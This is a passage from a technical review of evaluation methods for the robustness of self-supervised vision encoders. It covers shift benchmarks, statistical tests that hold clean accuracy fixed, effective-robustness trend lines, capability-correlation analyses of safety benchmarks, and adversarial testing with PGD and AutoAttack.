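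The evaluation also included harder versions of both real datasets, in which the label was correlated with the hospital or region in the training data. With the strongest correlation, crop matching reached 80.9% on Camelyon17 and 26.9% on FMoW, compared with 73.4% and 25.7% for supervised learning. Methods within a group varied a lot. On that Camelyon17 test, SimCLR scored 85.8% and BYOL 74.8%, and the supervised result had a standard deviation of about 6 points over ten seeds. The results suggest that self-supervised encoders help most when a model can use a shortcut, such as the hospital or region, to predict the training labels.

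Evaluators should report both probes when they have labelled shifted data. The ordinary probe estimates accuracy under an unexpected shift, and the retrained probe estimates how much accuracy a user could recover by labelling some new images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Dünkel and colleagues used CNS-Bench to compare vision transformers of the same size and design, and fine-tuned the self-supervised ones. The scores are relative corruption errors against AlexNet, so lower is better:

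| Pre-training | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.926 |
| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet-1k | 0.732 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| MoCo v3, ImageNet-1k | 0.669 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 0.636 |
| DeiT-3 (supervised, newer recipe) | 0.610 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pre-training improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. The results for DINO and MoCo v3 fit that conclusion, but the masked autoencoder does slightly worse than the supervised model trained on more data. The supervised baseline is also weak. DeiT-3, a supervised model in their comparison of architectures, beats every self-supervised model in the table, so much of the apparent advantage of self-supervision could come from a more modern training recipe. Because the score subtracts clean error, it also doesn't rank these models by their accuracy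 on the shifted images.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far an encoder's output moves when an image is edited, which requires no labels. They applied nine common edits, including JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes, at five strengths each. For each image and edit, they scaled the resulting feature vectors to length 1 and found the smallest ball that contains them all. The ball's radius, which they call DivergenceRadius, is 0 if the edit has no effect on the features and at most 1.

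DINOv2 encoders were more stable than CLIP encoders of the same size under six of the nine edits, for example JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084), and less stable under the other three, including defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108). Larger DINOv2 models were more stable than smaller ones, while larger CLIP models were mostly less stable.

Liu and colleagues classified images with a linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 86.6% on clean images and averaged 84.7% over the nine edits, with a low of 82.2% under defocus blur. On a food dataset, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 94.1% to an average of 89.3%, and frost alone lowered it by 9.1 points. The edits therefore reduced accuracy more on the food images, even though clean accuracy was higher there. They also compare these results with CLIP's, but CLIP classified by matching images to text, so differences in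 accuracy could come from the encoder or the classification method.

Across images, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. A linear fit on half the images predicted accuracy on the other half well, so an evaluator could use feature stability to find vulnerable images before labelling any. The radius is less suitable for ranking encoders. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a radius of 0 but be useless. The same radius can also mean different things in two models, because a movement of 0.1 is large if the features of unrelated images are only 0.2 apart.

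*Align & Invert* (2025) reports a more favourable result for DINOv2 under blur. On 100 ImageNet images, the features of individual patches stayed close to those of the original images, even with severe blurring or low resolution. The two findings are compatible because average patch similarity is a less strict measure than the radius of a ball that must contain the most extreme version of an image. Accuracy still has to be measured separately, since neither measure can replace it.

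DINOv3 clearly outperformed DINOv2 in one test of a different kind of shift, which involved telling real pictures from those made by generators absent from training. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that, with the same frozen readout, DINOv3 averaged 98.8 and DINOv2 94.7 over five test sets. The paper also suggests that a detector built on DINOv3 may withstand rescaling and blurring because DINOv3's training includes rescaled and blurred images. That is plausible, and this overlap between training and testing also makes a blur test easier.

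DINOv3 was less robust to wrong training labels, a different problem from changed images, than DINOv2 or ordinary ImageNet pre-training. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares the three as initializations for a chest X-ray classifier. With correct labels, DINOv3 had the highest AUROC at 90.3%, followed by DINOv2 at 89.0% and ImageNet pre-training at 86.4%. With 40% of the labels corrupted, DINOv3 came last at about 78%, behind DINOv2 at about 80% and ImageNet pre-training at 80.7%.

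## Holding clean accuracy fixed

A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too, so a higher score under shift may only reflect higher clean accuracy. To check for this, an evaluator can compare models with equal clean accuracy, or measure how shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy across many models and how far each model lies above or below that trend. Comparing matched models suits people who train their own and can adjust or repeat the training. Released encoders rarely have equal clean accuracy, so the trend is better for comparing them.

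### Testing whether two clean accuracies are equal

In the 2019 corruption test, the two networks that Hendrycks and colleagues compared reached 94.7% and 95.5% on the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images. If the networks' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.947 \times 0.053 + 0.955 \times 0.045}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3 points. The 0.8-point gap is 2.6 standard errors, and two equally accurate networks would differ by that much less than 1% of the time. The gap is therefore detectable.

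With only 1,000 test images, the standard error would be about 1 point and the same gap would not be significant. The 95% confidence interval would run from −1.1 to 2.7 points. An evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference in clean accuracy", but only because the test was too small to detect one.

The independence assumption is usually too pessimistic, because both networks classify the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones. McNemar's test, from 1947, allows for this by using only the images on which exactly one network is right. Let $b$ be the number that only the baseline gets right and $c$ the number that only the new network gets right. If the networks are equally accurate, each of these images is equally likely to favour either one, so

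$$z = \frac{c - b}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

behaves roughly like a standard normal variable. Wei and colleagues count right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes for a single model in much the same way.

The 2019 accuracies mean 530 errors for the label-only network and 450 for the rotation network, so $c - b = 80$. The rest depends on how many errors they share:

| Errors in common | Only the rotation network right ($c$) | Only the baseline right ($b$) | Standard error | $z$ |
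|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (independent errors) | 506 | 426 | 0.31 points | 2.6 |
| 300 | 230 | 150 | 0.19 points | 4.1 |
| 400 | 130 | 50 | 0.13 points | 6.0 |

The more errors the networks share, the stronger the evidence that the 0.8-point gap is real. An evaluator who saves the prediction for every image can run this test without rerunning the networks.

CIFAR-10-C contains 95 corrupted versions of each photograph, so a model's 950,000 predictions on it are far from independent. A simple solution is a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly samples photographs with replacement, keeps all versions of each one together, and recomputes the difference between the models for each sample.

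### Choosing an equivalence margin

To claim that two accuracies are practically equal, an evaluator has to state in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, called the equivalence margin. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests at the 5% level, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

For the 2019 networks, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3 points if the errors are independent. It extends beyond margins of ±0.5 and ±1 points but fits within ±1.5. Few people would call a 1.5-point difference negligible, though, because it is more than a quarter of the baseline's error rate.

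The margin should depend on how much of a difference in shifted accuracy the clean gap could explain. Near 95% clean accuracy and 72% corrupted accuracy, one clean point corresponds to roughly three corrupted points on a typical trend (the calculation is below). To keep clean accuracy from explaining more than one point of a difference in corrupted accuracy, the margin should be about 0.3 points. Testing on 10,000 images is too few for that margin. Even if the two networks had the same clean accuracy, the interval for their difference would be ±0.5 points if their errors were independent. Narrowing it to ±0.3 would take about 28,000 images, or fewer if the networks share many errors.

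Matching models by their test scores also introduces a bias. If an evaluator searches 50 models for pairs with the same clean accuracy, some pairs will contain one model that was lucky on those images and one that was unlucky, so their true accuracies will differ. Choosing the pairs on one half of the clean test set and measuring the gap in clean accuracy on the other half avoids this bias.

All these calculations treat the trained networks as fixed, so testing more images can't show how much the gap would change with another training seed. Two later studies also found that rotation prediction improved clean accuracy, but only one gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

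### A matched comparison from 2026

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) shows how much unequal clean accuracy can affect the result of a robustness comparison. The study started from a small vision transformer pre-trained as a masked autoencoder on ImageNet-100. One group of networks began with its weights and was then fine-tuned on labels. A second group began with random weights and learned the labels while copying the pre-trained network's attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other patch.

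Ponnock measured robustness as average accuracy on four sets of naturally shifted images divided by clean accuracy. The threshold for a meaningful gap in this ratio was set in advance at 0.01. Training stopped once clean accuracy had levelled off. The table gives the gap between the fine-tuned and attention-copying networks. For the second comparison, Ponnock retrained the attention-copying networks for the full 300 epochs.

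| Seed | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | Clean accuracy, attention copied | Robustness gap | Clean accuracy, attention copied, full training | Robustness gap, full training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 82.5% | 0.058 | 88.5% | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.015) |
| 1 | 89.0% | 86.1% | 0.032 | 87.9% | 0.001 (−0.010 to 0.012) |
| 2 | 89.3% | 88.0% | 0.018 | 88.3% | 0.011 (0.000 to 0.022) |

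Most of the apparent difference between the methods disappeared once the second group had trained for long enough. Ponnock concludes that the original gap came largely from stopping training too early, and the table supports this well.

The evidence that the remaining gap is negligible is weaker. Two of the three gaps are below 0.01 and indistinguishable from zero, but their intervals extend past 0.01, and even the narrower 90% intervals would reach about 0.013 and 0.0104. The equivalence test therefore does not show that the gap is below the 0.01 threshold for any of the three seeds, although seed 1 comes very close.

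Ponnock also matched the models directly, using checkpoints saved during training. At about 88% clean accuracy, the three gaps were 0.004, −0.003 and 0.005. The gaps were much less consistent at lower accuracies. Three attention-copying networks that differed only in their seed had robustness ratios between 0.437 and 0.480 at the same clean accuracy of 82.5%. This spread is larger than most of the differences between methods that such a comparison is meant to detect.

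Checkpoints with matched clean accuracy can also differ in how far training has progressed. Ponnock compared a fine-tuned network midway through its schedule with one that had finished a shorter schedule. Their clean accuracies were 87.1% and 87.2%, but their robustness ratios differed by 2 points. Matching clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a fair comparison when only one model has finished training.

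The equal four-test averages also hide some differences. After full training, fine-tuned networks still led by 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard photographs. On synthetic corruptions such as noise and blur, the one fine-tuned network that Ponnock tested scored about 4.5 points higher than the attention-copying networks.

### Measuring robustness against a trend

When no matched models are available, an evaluator can predict each model's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy, then check whether it does better under shift than other models with the same clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* after testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They use this comparison rather than absolute shifted accuracy or the size of the drop, which can rank two models in opposite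 orders, as happened with DINO and the masked autoencoder.

They fitted a baseline $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, using 78 standard models trained without any special robustness method. A model's effective robustness is what remains:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

An ordinary model has $\rho$ near zero however accurate it is. On ImageNet-V2, the baseline fitted the standard models almost perfectly, and most robustness methods did not clearly improve on it under natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but even these gained little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million Google images had −0.23 points.

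Effective robustness can be positive even when a method lowers accuracy on shifted data. Adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training. They had lost so much clean accuracy that the baseline predicted even lower shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and require both numbers to be positive.

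Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely such trends hold, with more than 3,000 trained models. The method has three steps. The evaluator measures each model's clean and shifted accuracy, plots one against the other on a probit scale, and fits a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = w\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}) + a$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 72.3% into 0.59 and 94.7% into 1.62. The scale spreads out accuracies near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy the line gives for a model with the same clean accuracy.

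The fits are often very good, with $R^2$, the share of variance explained, at 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for the fog corruption of CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW. Changing a model's size, its training length or the number of training images from the same source moved it along the line. Even random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw pixels usually followed the trend. Miller and colleagues report that self-supervised models follow it too, and their ImageNet collection includes SimSiam, SimCLRv2 and SwAV encoders. This suggests that many self-supervised encoders trained on ImageNet are about as robust to these natural shifts as their clean accuracy predicts.

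### Why the trend can be a line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified two-class problem. Inputs from class $y$, which is 1 or −1, follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

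Suppose the shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$, adds a step of length $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise by $\gamma$. Putting the new mean and noise into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

When the input has many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier then falls on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, regardless of how it was trained.

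The derivation also shows how models could depart from the line. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to align with it, so adversarial accuracy need not follow clean accuracy. Pre-training on images that contain information about the shift can produce a $\theta$ that is less affected by $\Delta$, which would put the model above the line. Noise can also change the relative spread of the data in different directions, so that some classifiers lose more accuracy than others with the same clean accuracy.

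### The 2019 gain after allowing for clean accuracy

On the probit scale, the 2019 gain in clean accuracy is 0.079, from 1.616 to 1.695. If the trend line has a slope of 1, expected corrupted accuracy rises by the same amount, from 0.592 to 0.671, or from 72.3% to 74.9%. The rotation network reached 76.9%, so under this assumption the clean gain predicts 2.6 of the 4.6 points and leaves about 2.0 unexplained.

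The assumed slope matters a great deal:

| Assumed slope | Corrupted accuracy predicted from the clean gain | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 73.3% | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 74.9% | 2.0 points |
| 1.5 | 76.1% | 0.8 points |
| 1.82 | 76.9% | None |

The first slope comes from the simplified theory, in which the line passes through the origin on probit axes, so the baseline network's two accuracies determine it. That theory covers two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so this slope is only a rough lower value. A proper estimate would need many networks trained on labels alone and tested on the same corruptions.

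Sampling error in the clean accuracies adds more uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the clean gap is 0.2 to 1.4 points. At a slope of 1, a 0.2-point gap would explain only 0.6 points of the corruption gain, while a 1.4-point gap would explain all of it. Rotation prediction probably improved robustness in 2019, but the evidence for a benefit beyond clean accuracy is much weaker than the 4.6-point gain suggests.

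The same calculation shows why dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy doesn't remove the influence of clean accuracy. If a model moves exactly along the line with slope 1, from 94.7% clean and 72.3% corrupted to 95.5% and 74.9%, its effective robustness stays at zero, but the ratio rises from 0.763 to 0.784. Hesse and colleagues used this ratio for their 326 models, so some of the correlation they found between clean accuracy and robustness may come from this effect.

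The two definitions can give opposite trends. Ponnock calls the ratio "effective robustness" and finds that it rises steadily in networks that train for longer before stopping, but that the distance from a fitted line falls. A paper that reports effective robustness should therefore give the formula.

### Where the trend fails

The line fits poorly for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, one of the corruptions in the 2019 test, explaining only 44% of the variance in accuracy between models. Miller and colleagues then added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, which affects each direction in proportion to its natural variation. With this noise, the line explained 93% of the variance. Their theory predicts this improvement.

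This matters for the 2019 result because rotation prediction had its largest reported gain on Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on that corruption, so effective robustness is close to meaningless there. Miller and colleagues found good linear fits for eight other corruptions: fog, brightness, snow, defocus blur, spatter, elastic distortion, frost and saturation. Recalculating the rotation result on these eight, with a separate line for each, would be more reliable than using one slope for the average over all nineteen. Linear fits are mostly better for ImageNet corruptions than for CIFAR-10 corruptions, but Miller and colleagues did not establish why.

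Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift less well on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue scans from different hospitals. Networks with 95% accuracy on scans from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on scans from a new one. Averaging ten training runs for each model left the $R^2$ between the two accuracies almost unchanged, at 0.39 compared with 0.40, so random seeds are not the main cause of the spread. Stopping training at the best accuracy on familiar hospitals raised $R^2$ to 0.77. Changing the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals also raised it to 0.77, and to 0.95 when combined with averaging over seeds. But these networks all had high clean accuracy, so the fit might not hold for weaker ones.

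Sometimes different groups of models follow different lines. On iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained only on iWildCam, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning can move the pre-trained models off their line. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, pre-trained and newly trained models share a line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pre-training on ImageNet makes a network better at handling varied camera angles, which would help with wildlife photographs but not with satellite images taken from above.

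Higher clean accuracy can even go with lower accuracy under distribution shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the class, can be enough to reverse the usual positive correlation between the two accuracies. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in these conditions. This is a practical concern for large datasets with automatically generated labels.

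How well clean accuracy predicts performance under shift also depends on the type of shift. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports that networks trained with different settings could have similar clean accuracy but perform very differently on new classes, which required a new probe. On corrupted versions of familiar classes, clean accuracy was the best predictor tested, although it did not always work.

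An evaluator should plot the models and report $R^2$ before quoting any residual. When the shifted images have no labels, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial substitute for this check. It compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer on clean images and on shifted images. If these agreement rates lie on a line, accuracy tends to as well, so unlabelled images can help show whether the trend method is likely to work.

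### Models with different pre-training data

The trend method requires a clean test set that matches the training data. This is easy when every model was trained on ImageNet, but released encoders were often trained on other datasets. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of clean test set can reverse the result.

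One study compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the clean test, the YFCC models lay above the line that predicts the ImageNet models' shifted accuracy from their clean accuracy, so they looked more robust. When the clean test was drawn from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust. A model does relatively badly on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts too low a shifted accuracy for it, and ordinary shifted accuracy looks like extra robustness.

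Their solution uses both clean tests at once. With accuracies $x$ and $y$ on the two, they fit

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where the logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, serves the same purpose as the probit and expit is its inverse. The fit is a plane instead of a line. To get models at many points on the plane, they also trained networks on mixtures of the two datasets in varying proportions.

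The table shows average effective robustness, in points, over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in unusual positions and settings.

| Training data | ImageNet as the only clean test | Two clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also predicts far better in some cases, raising $R^2$ on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982 for models involving LAION. Shi, Carlini and colleagues conclude that CLIP models that classify images without fine-tuning have no real advantage in effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) had compared CLIP's robustness only with that of ImageNet-trained models, and credited CLIP's advantage to its training data. The later result suggests that much of that advantage came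 from the choice of reference.

The two-test method can hide a real difference between the two groups of models, because the models under comparison also help to fit the plane and the second accuracy largely indicates which dataset a model was trained on. Shi, Carlini and colleagues partly address this problem by applying the plane to models that were not used to fit it. For CLIP models that another group trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. But 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R alone, so it is too strong to claim no advantage on every shift.

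SLIP adds SimCLR's self-supervised crop matching to CLIP's training on captions. After controlling for accuracy on two clean test sets, SLIP models trained on YFCC had an average effective robustness of 3.2 points, compared with −1.3 for CLIP models from the same researchers. The difference favors self-supervised training, but it varied between test sets, and the SLIP models had a standard deviation of 2 points. Shi, Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from it, because SimCLR trains on heavily altered crops and may change the effective training data.

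The method is hard to apply to large self-supervised encoders. It needs a labelled clean test set from each training source, and DINOv2's pre-training images have no labels. For YFCC and LAION, Shi, Carlini and colleagues generated labels by matching captions to ImageNet class names, which isn't possible for images without captions. They also say that their method doesn't directly apply to models with private training data. In practice, an evaluator can instead calculate effective robustness separately against two or more clean test sets, such as ImageNet and a labelled set of web photographs. If an encoder's advantage disappears when the reference changes, the evaluator shouldn't attribute that advantage to the training method.

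The trend can also separate the effect of clean accuracy from that of other model properties, such as size. Dünkel and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy on generated shifts. After controlling for clean accuracy, they found a partial correlation of −0.36 between size and shifted accuracy within the DeiT-3 family. Larger models were more robust because they were more accurate in general, but at the same clean accuracy they did slightly worse on shifted data.

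### Whether benchmarks track general capability

The same concern applies to whole benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores presented as measures of safety mostly track general capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. For language models, they measured capability with a single score that summarises many standard tests. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy and calculated its rank correlation with each safety score. They treat a correlation below 40% as low.

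| Score for image classifiers | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Resistance to a standard adversarial attack | −41.8% |
| RMS calibration error | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 98.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A is nearly redundant with clean accuracy, while the adversarial test measures something distinct. The negative figure comes from models with adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy, so it may largely reflect that trade-off. The two calibration scores differ because RMS calibration error only compares confidence with accuracy, while the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer) also includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

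A rank correlation near 100% mainly shows that, across models of widely varying quality, those that score higher on one test also score higher on the other. Two encoders within a point of each other on ImageNet could still differ noticeably on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that the relation between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy is not one straight line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so weaker models score close to chance and accuracy climbs steeply for stronger ones. A rank correlation can't detect this bend, but a single fitted line would give misleading residuals on both sides of it.

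Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and favour benchmarks with low correlations. They doubt that asking evaluators to control for capability will work. Early work on corruptions proposed scores that controlled for it, but later work returned to scores that track clean accuracy. Their warning about incentives is reasonable, but a benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Someone whose photographs include fog needs to know a model's accuracy in fog, however well ImageNet accuracy predicts it. The correlation is a reason to report the residual alongside that accuracy.

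Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended this kind of analysis to language models that act as agents, with up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks. They found that the correlation between safety and capability can depend on the metric. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records), but only 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone.

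Small collections of models also gave unreliable correlations. Across seven models, scores on R-Judge and a benchmark of harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Comparisons of self-supervised encoders often include few models, and five or ten are too few to reliably estimate how robustness or calibration relates to clean accuracy. It is better to fit the trend on a large set of other classifiers that choose among the same classes, then compare the encoders with that trend.

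## Testing with adversarial perturbations

Encoders with equal clean accuracy can still differ widely once an attacker chooses the change to each image.

A corruption test averages accuracy over changes fixed in advance, while an adversarial test counts an image as correct only if no allowed change produces a wrong label. If ten corruptions each cause mistakes on a different tenth of the images, average accuracy is 90%, but an attacker who can choose the corruption for each image reduces accuracy to zero.

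### The bound and projected gradient descent

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the attacker's options as all valid images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The most common distance is the largest change to any pixel value, which gives

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

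for an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values and a perturbation $\delta$. A standard bound is $\epsilon = 8/255$. If $h(x)$ is the predicted label, adversarial accuracy over $n$ images is

$$A_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large network, so evaluators run an attack that searches for a harmful $\delta$. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

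1. Start from the original image or a random point within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that makes the correct label less likely.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\eta$ according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip each value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the valid range.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the label is wrong.

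In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) perturb images in 20 steps of 2/255, with a bound of 8/255. A pixel value of 100 can therefore move only between 92 and 108. Crossing that range takes eight of the 20 steps, so the search has steps left to change direction.

The measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy, because a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists.

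### Checking for hidden gradients

PGD can fail on a classifier that is easy to fool if the gradient contains no useful information. Croce and Hein trace one such failure, in a published CIFAR-10 defence, to the classifier's extreme confidence. When the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant changed none of its predicted labels but made PGD much more effective.

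This could distort comparisons of probes on frozen encoders. A weak penalty on a probe's weights can produce large weights and extreme confidence, so one encoder might look more robust than another only because of its probe's scale. Several checks help to detect hidden gradients:

- **More steps and other step sizes.** Extra steps alone are weak evidence, because Croce and Hein found that the loss soon levels off when the step size is fixed.
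- **A much larger bound.** At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. If accuracy stays well above chance there, the attack is broken.
- **A gradient-free attack.** If an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs does more damage than PGD at the same bound, the gradients are misleading.
- **A loss that ignores scale.** Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio, which uses the raw class scores $z$:

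$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the top three scores are 10, 8 and 4 and the top label is correct, the loss is −1/3, and it stays −1/3 if every score is a hundred times larger.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a form of the ratio loss, and both reduce their step size automatically when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

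Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack. It gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. They present it as a minimum test, not as proof of robustness. RobustBench, a leaderboard of adversarial defences, lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy for each defence, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

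### Attacking the features or the output

A self-supervised encoder can serve many tasks, so an evaluator has to decide what the attack should disrupt. An output attack raises the loss of the finished classifier. A feature attack ignores the classifier and moves the encoder's features as far as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert_2$$

A perturbation can move the features a long way without changing the predicted label. Let $d$ be the change in the features, and let $w_y$ and $w_j$ be a linear probe's weights for the correct class and another class. The probe switches to class $j$ only if $(w_j - w_y) \cdot d$ exceeds the original gap between the two scores. With ten classes, these weight differences span at most nine dimensions. A base-size vision transformer has 768 feature dimensions, so at least 759 are orthogonal to the weight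 differences, and movement within them has no effect on the label.

Feature attacks and output attacks search the same set of images, so a feature attack can overstate a classifier's worst-case accuracy but can't understate it. A claim about a particular classifier therefore needs an output attack.

Feature attacks are still useful for studying an encoder that many systems share. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) built one that lowers the cosine similarity between the original and attacked features. They first subtract the average feature vector, because some encoders' features aren't centred on zero, which makes the raw similarities less meaningful. They found that attacking one task's output does the most damage to that task but transfers poorly to others, while a single feature attack can disrupt both classification and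 segmentation.

A feature attack's relative efficiency is the accuracy drop it causes divided by the drop an output attack causes. If an output attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 0% and a feature attack cuts it from 90% to 9%, the relative efficiency is 81/90, or 90%.

### Attacking through a frozen or fine-tuned encoder

Training doesn't change a frozen encoder's weights, but an attacker can still compute gradients through it. An evaluator who stored the features to train a probe must therefore run the encoder again for the attack. A nearest-neighbour vote has no useful gradient, so testing it requires a feature attack or a gradient-free attack.

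Whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned also affects what a real attacker would know. Anyone can download a public encoder, so an attacker who targets a frozen copy is missing only the small readout trained on top of it. Fine-tuning produces new weights that the owner may keep private. Most tests assume that the attacker has the final weights in both cases, and an evaluator should report this assumption.

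### Seven self-supervised encoders against one supervised encoder

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised methods with one supervised network in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. For the main comparison, all eight encoders were ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet, then frozen and fitted with linear classifiers. They tested the encoders on ImageNet and nine smaller classification datasets.

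They used 34 attack configurations. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image, including five versions of PGD and an attack that changes a single pixel. The other sixteen compute universal perturbations, each a single pattern added to every image.

On the nine smaller datasets, DINO and MoCo v3 had nearly equal clean accuracy, at 80.7% and 80.5%, but averaged 35.6% and 40.3% under attack. MoCo v3 did better on all nine. On ImageNet, it also did better than the supervised network despite lower clean accuracy:

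| ImageNet encoder | Clean | All 34 attacks | 18 per-image attacks | 16 universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 27.3% | 41.9% |
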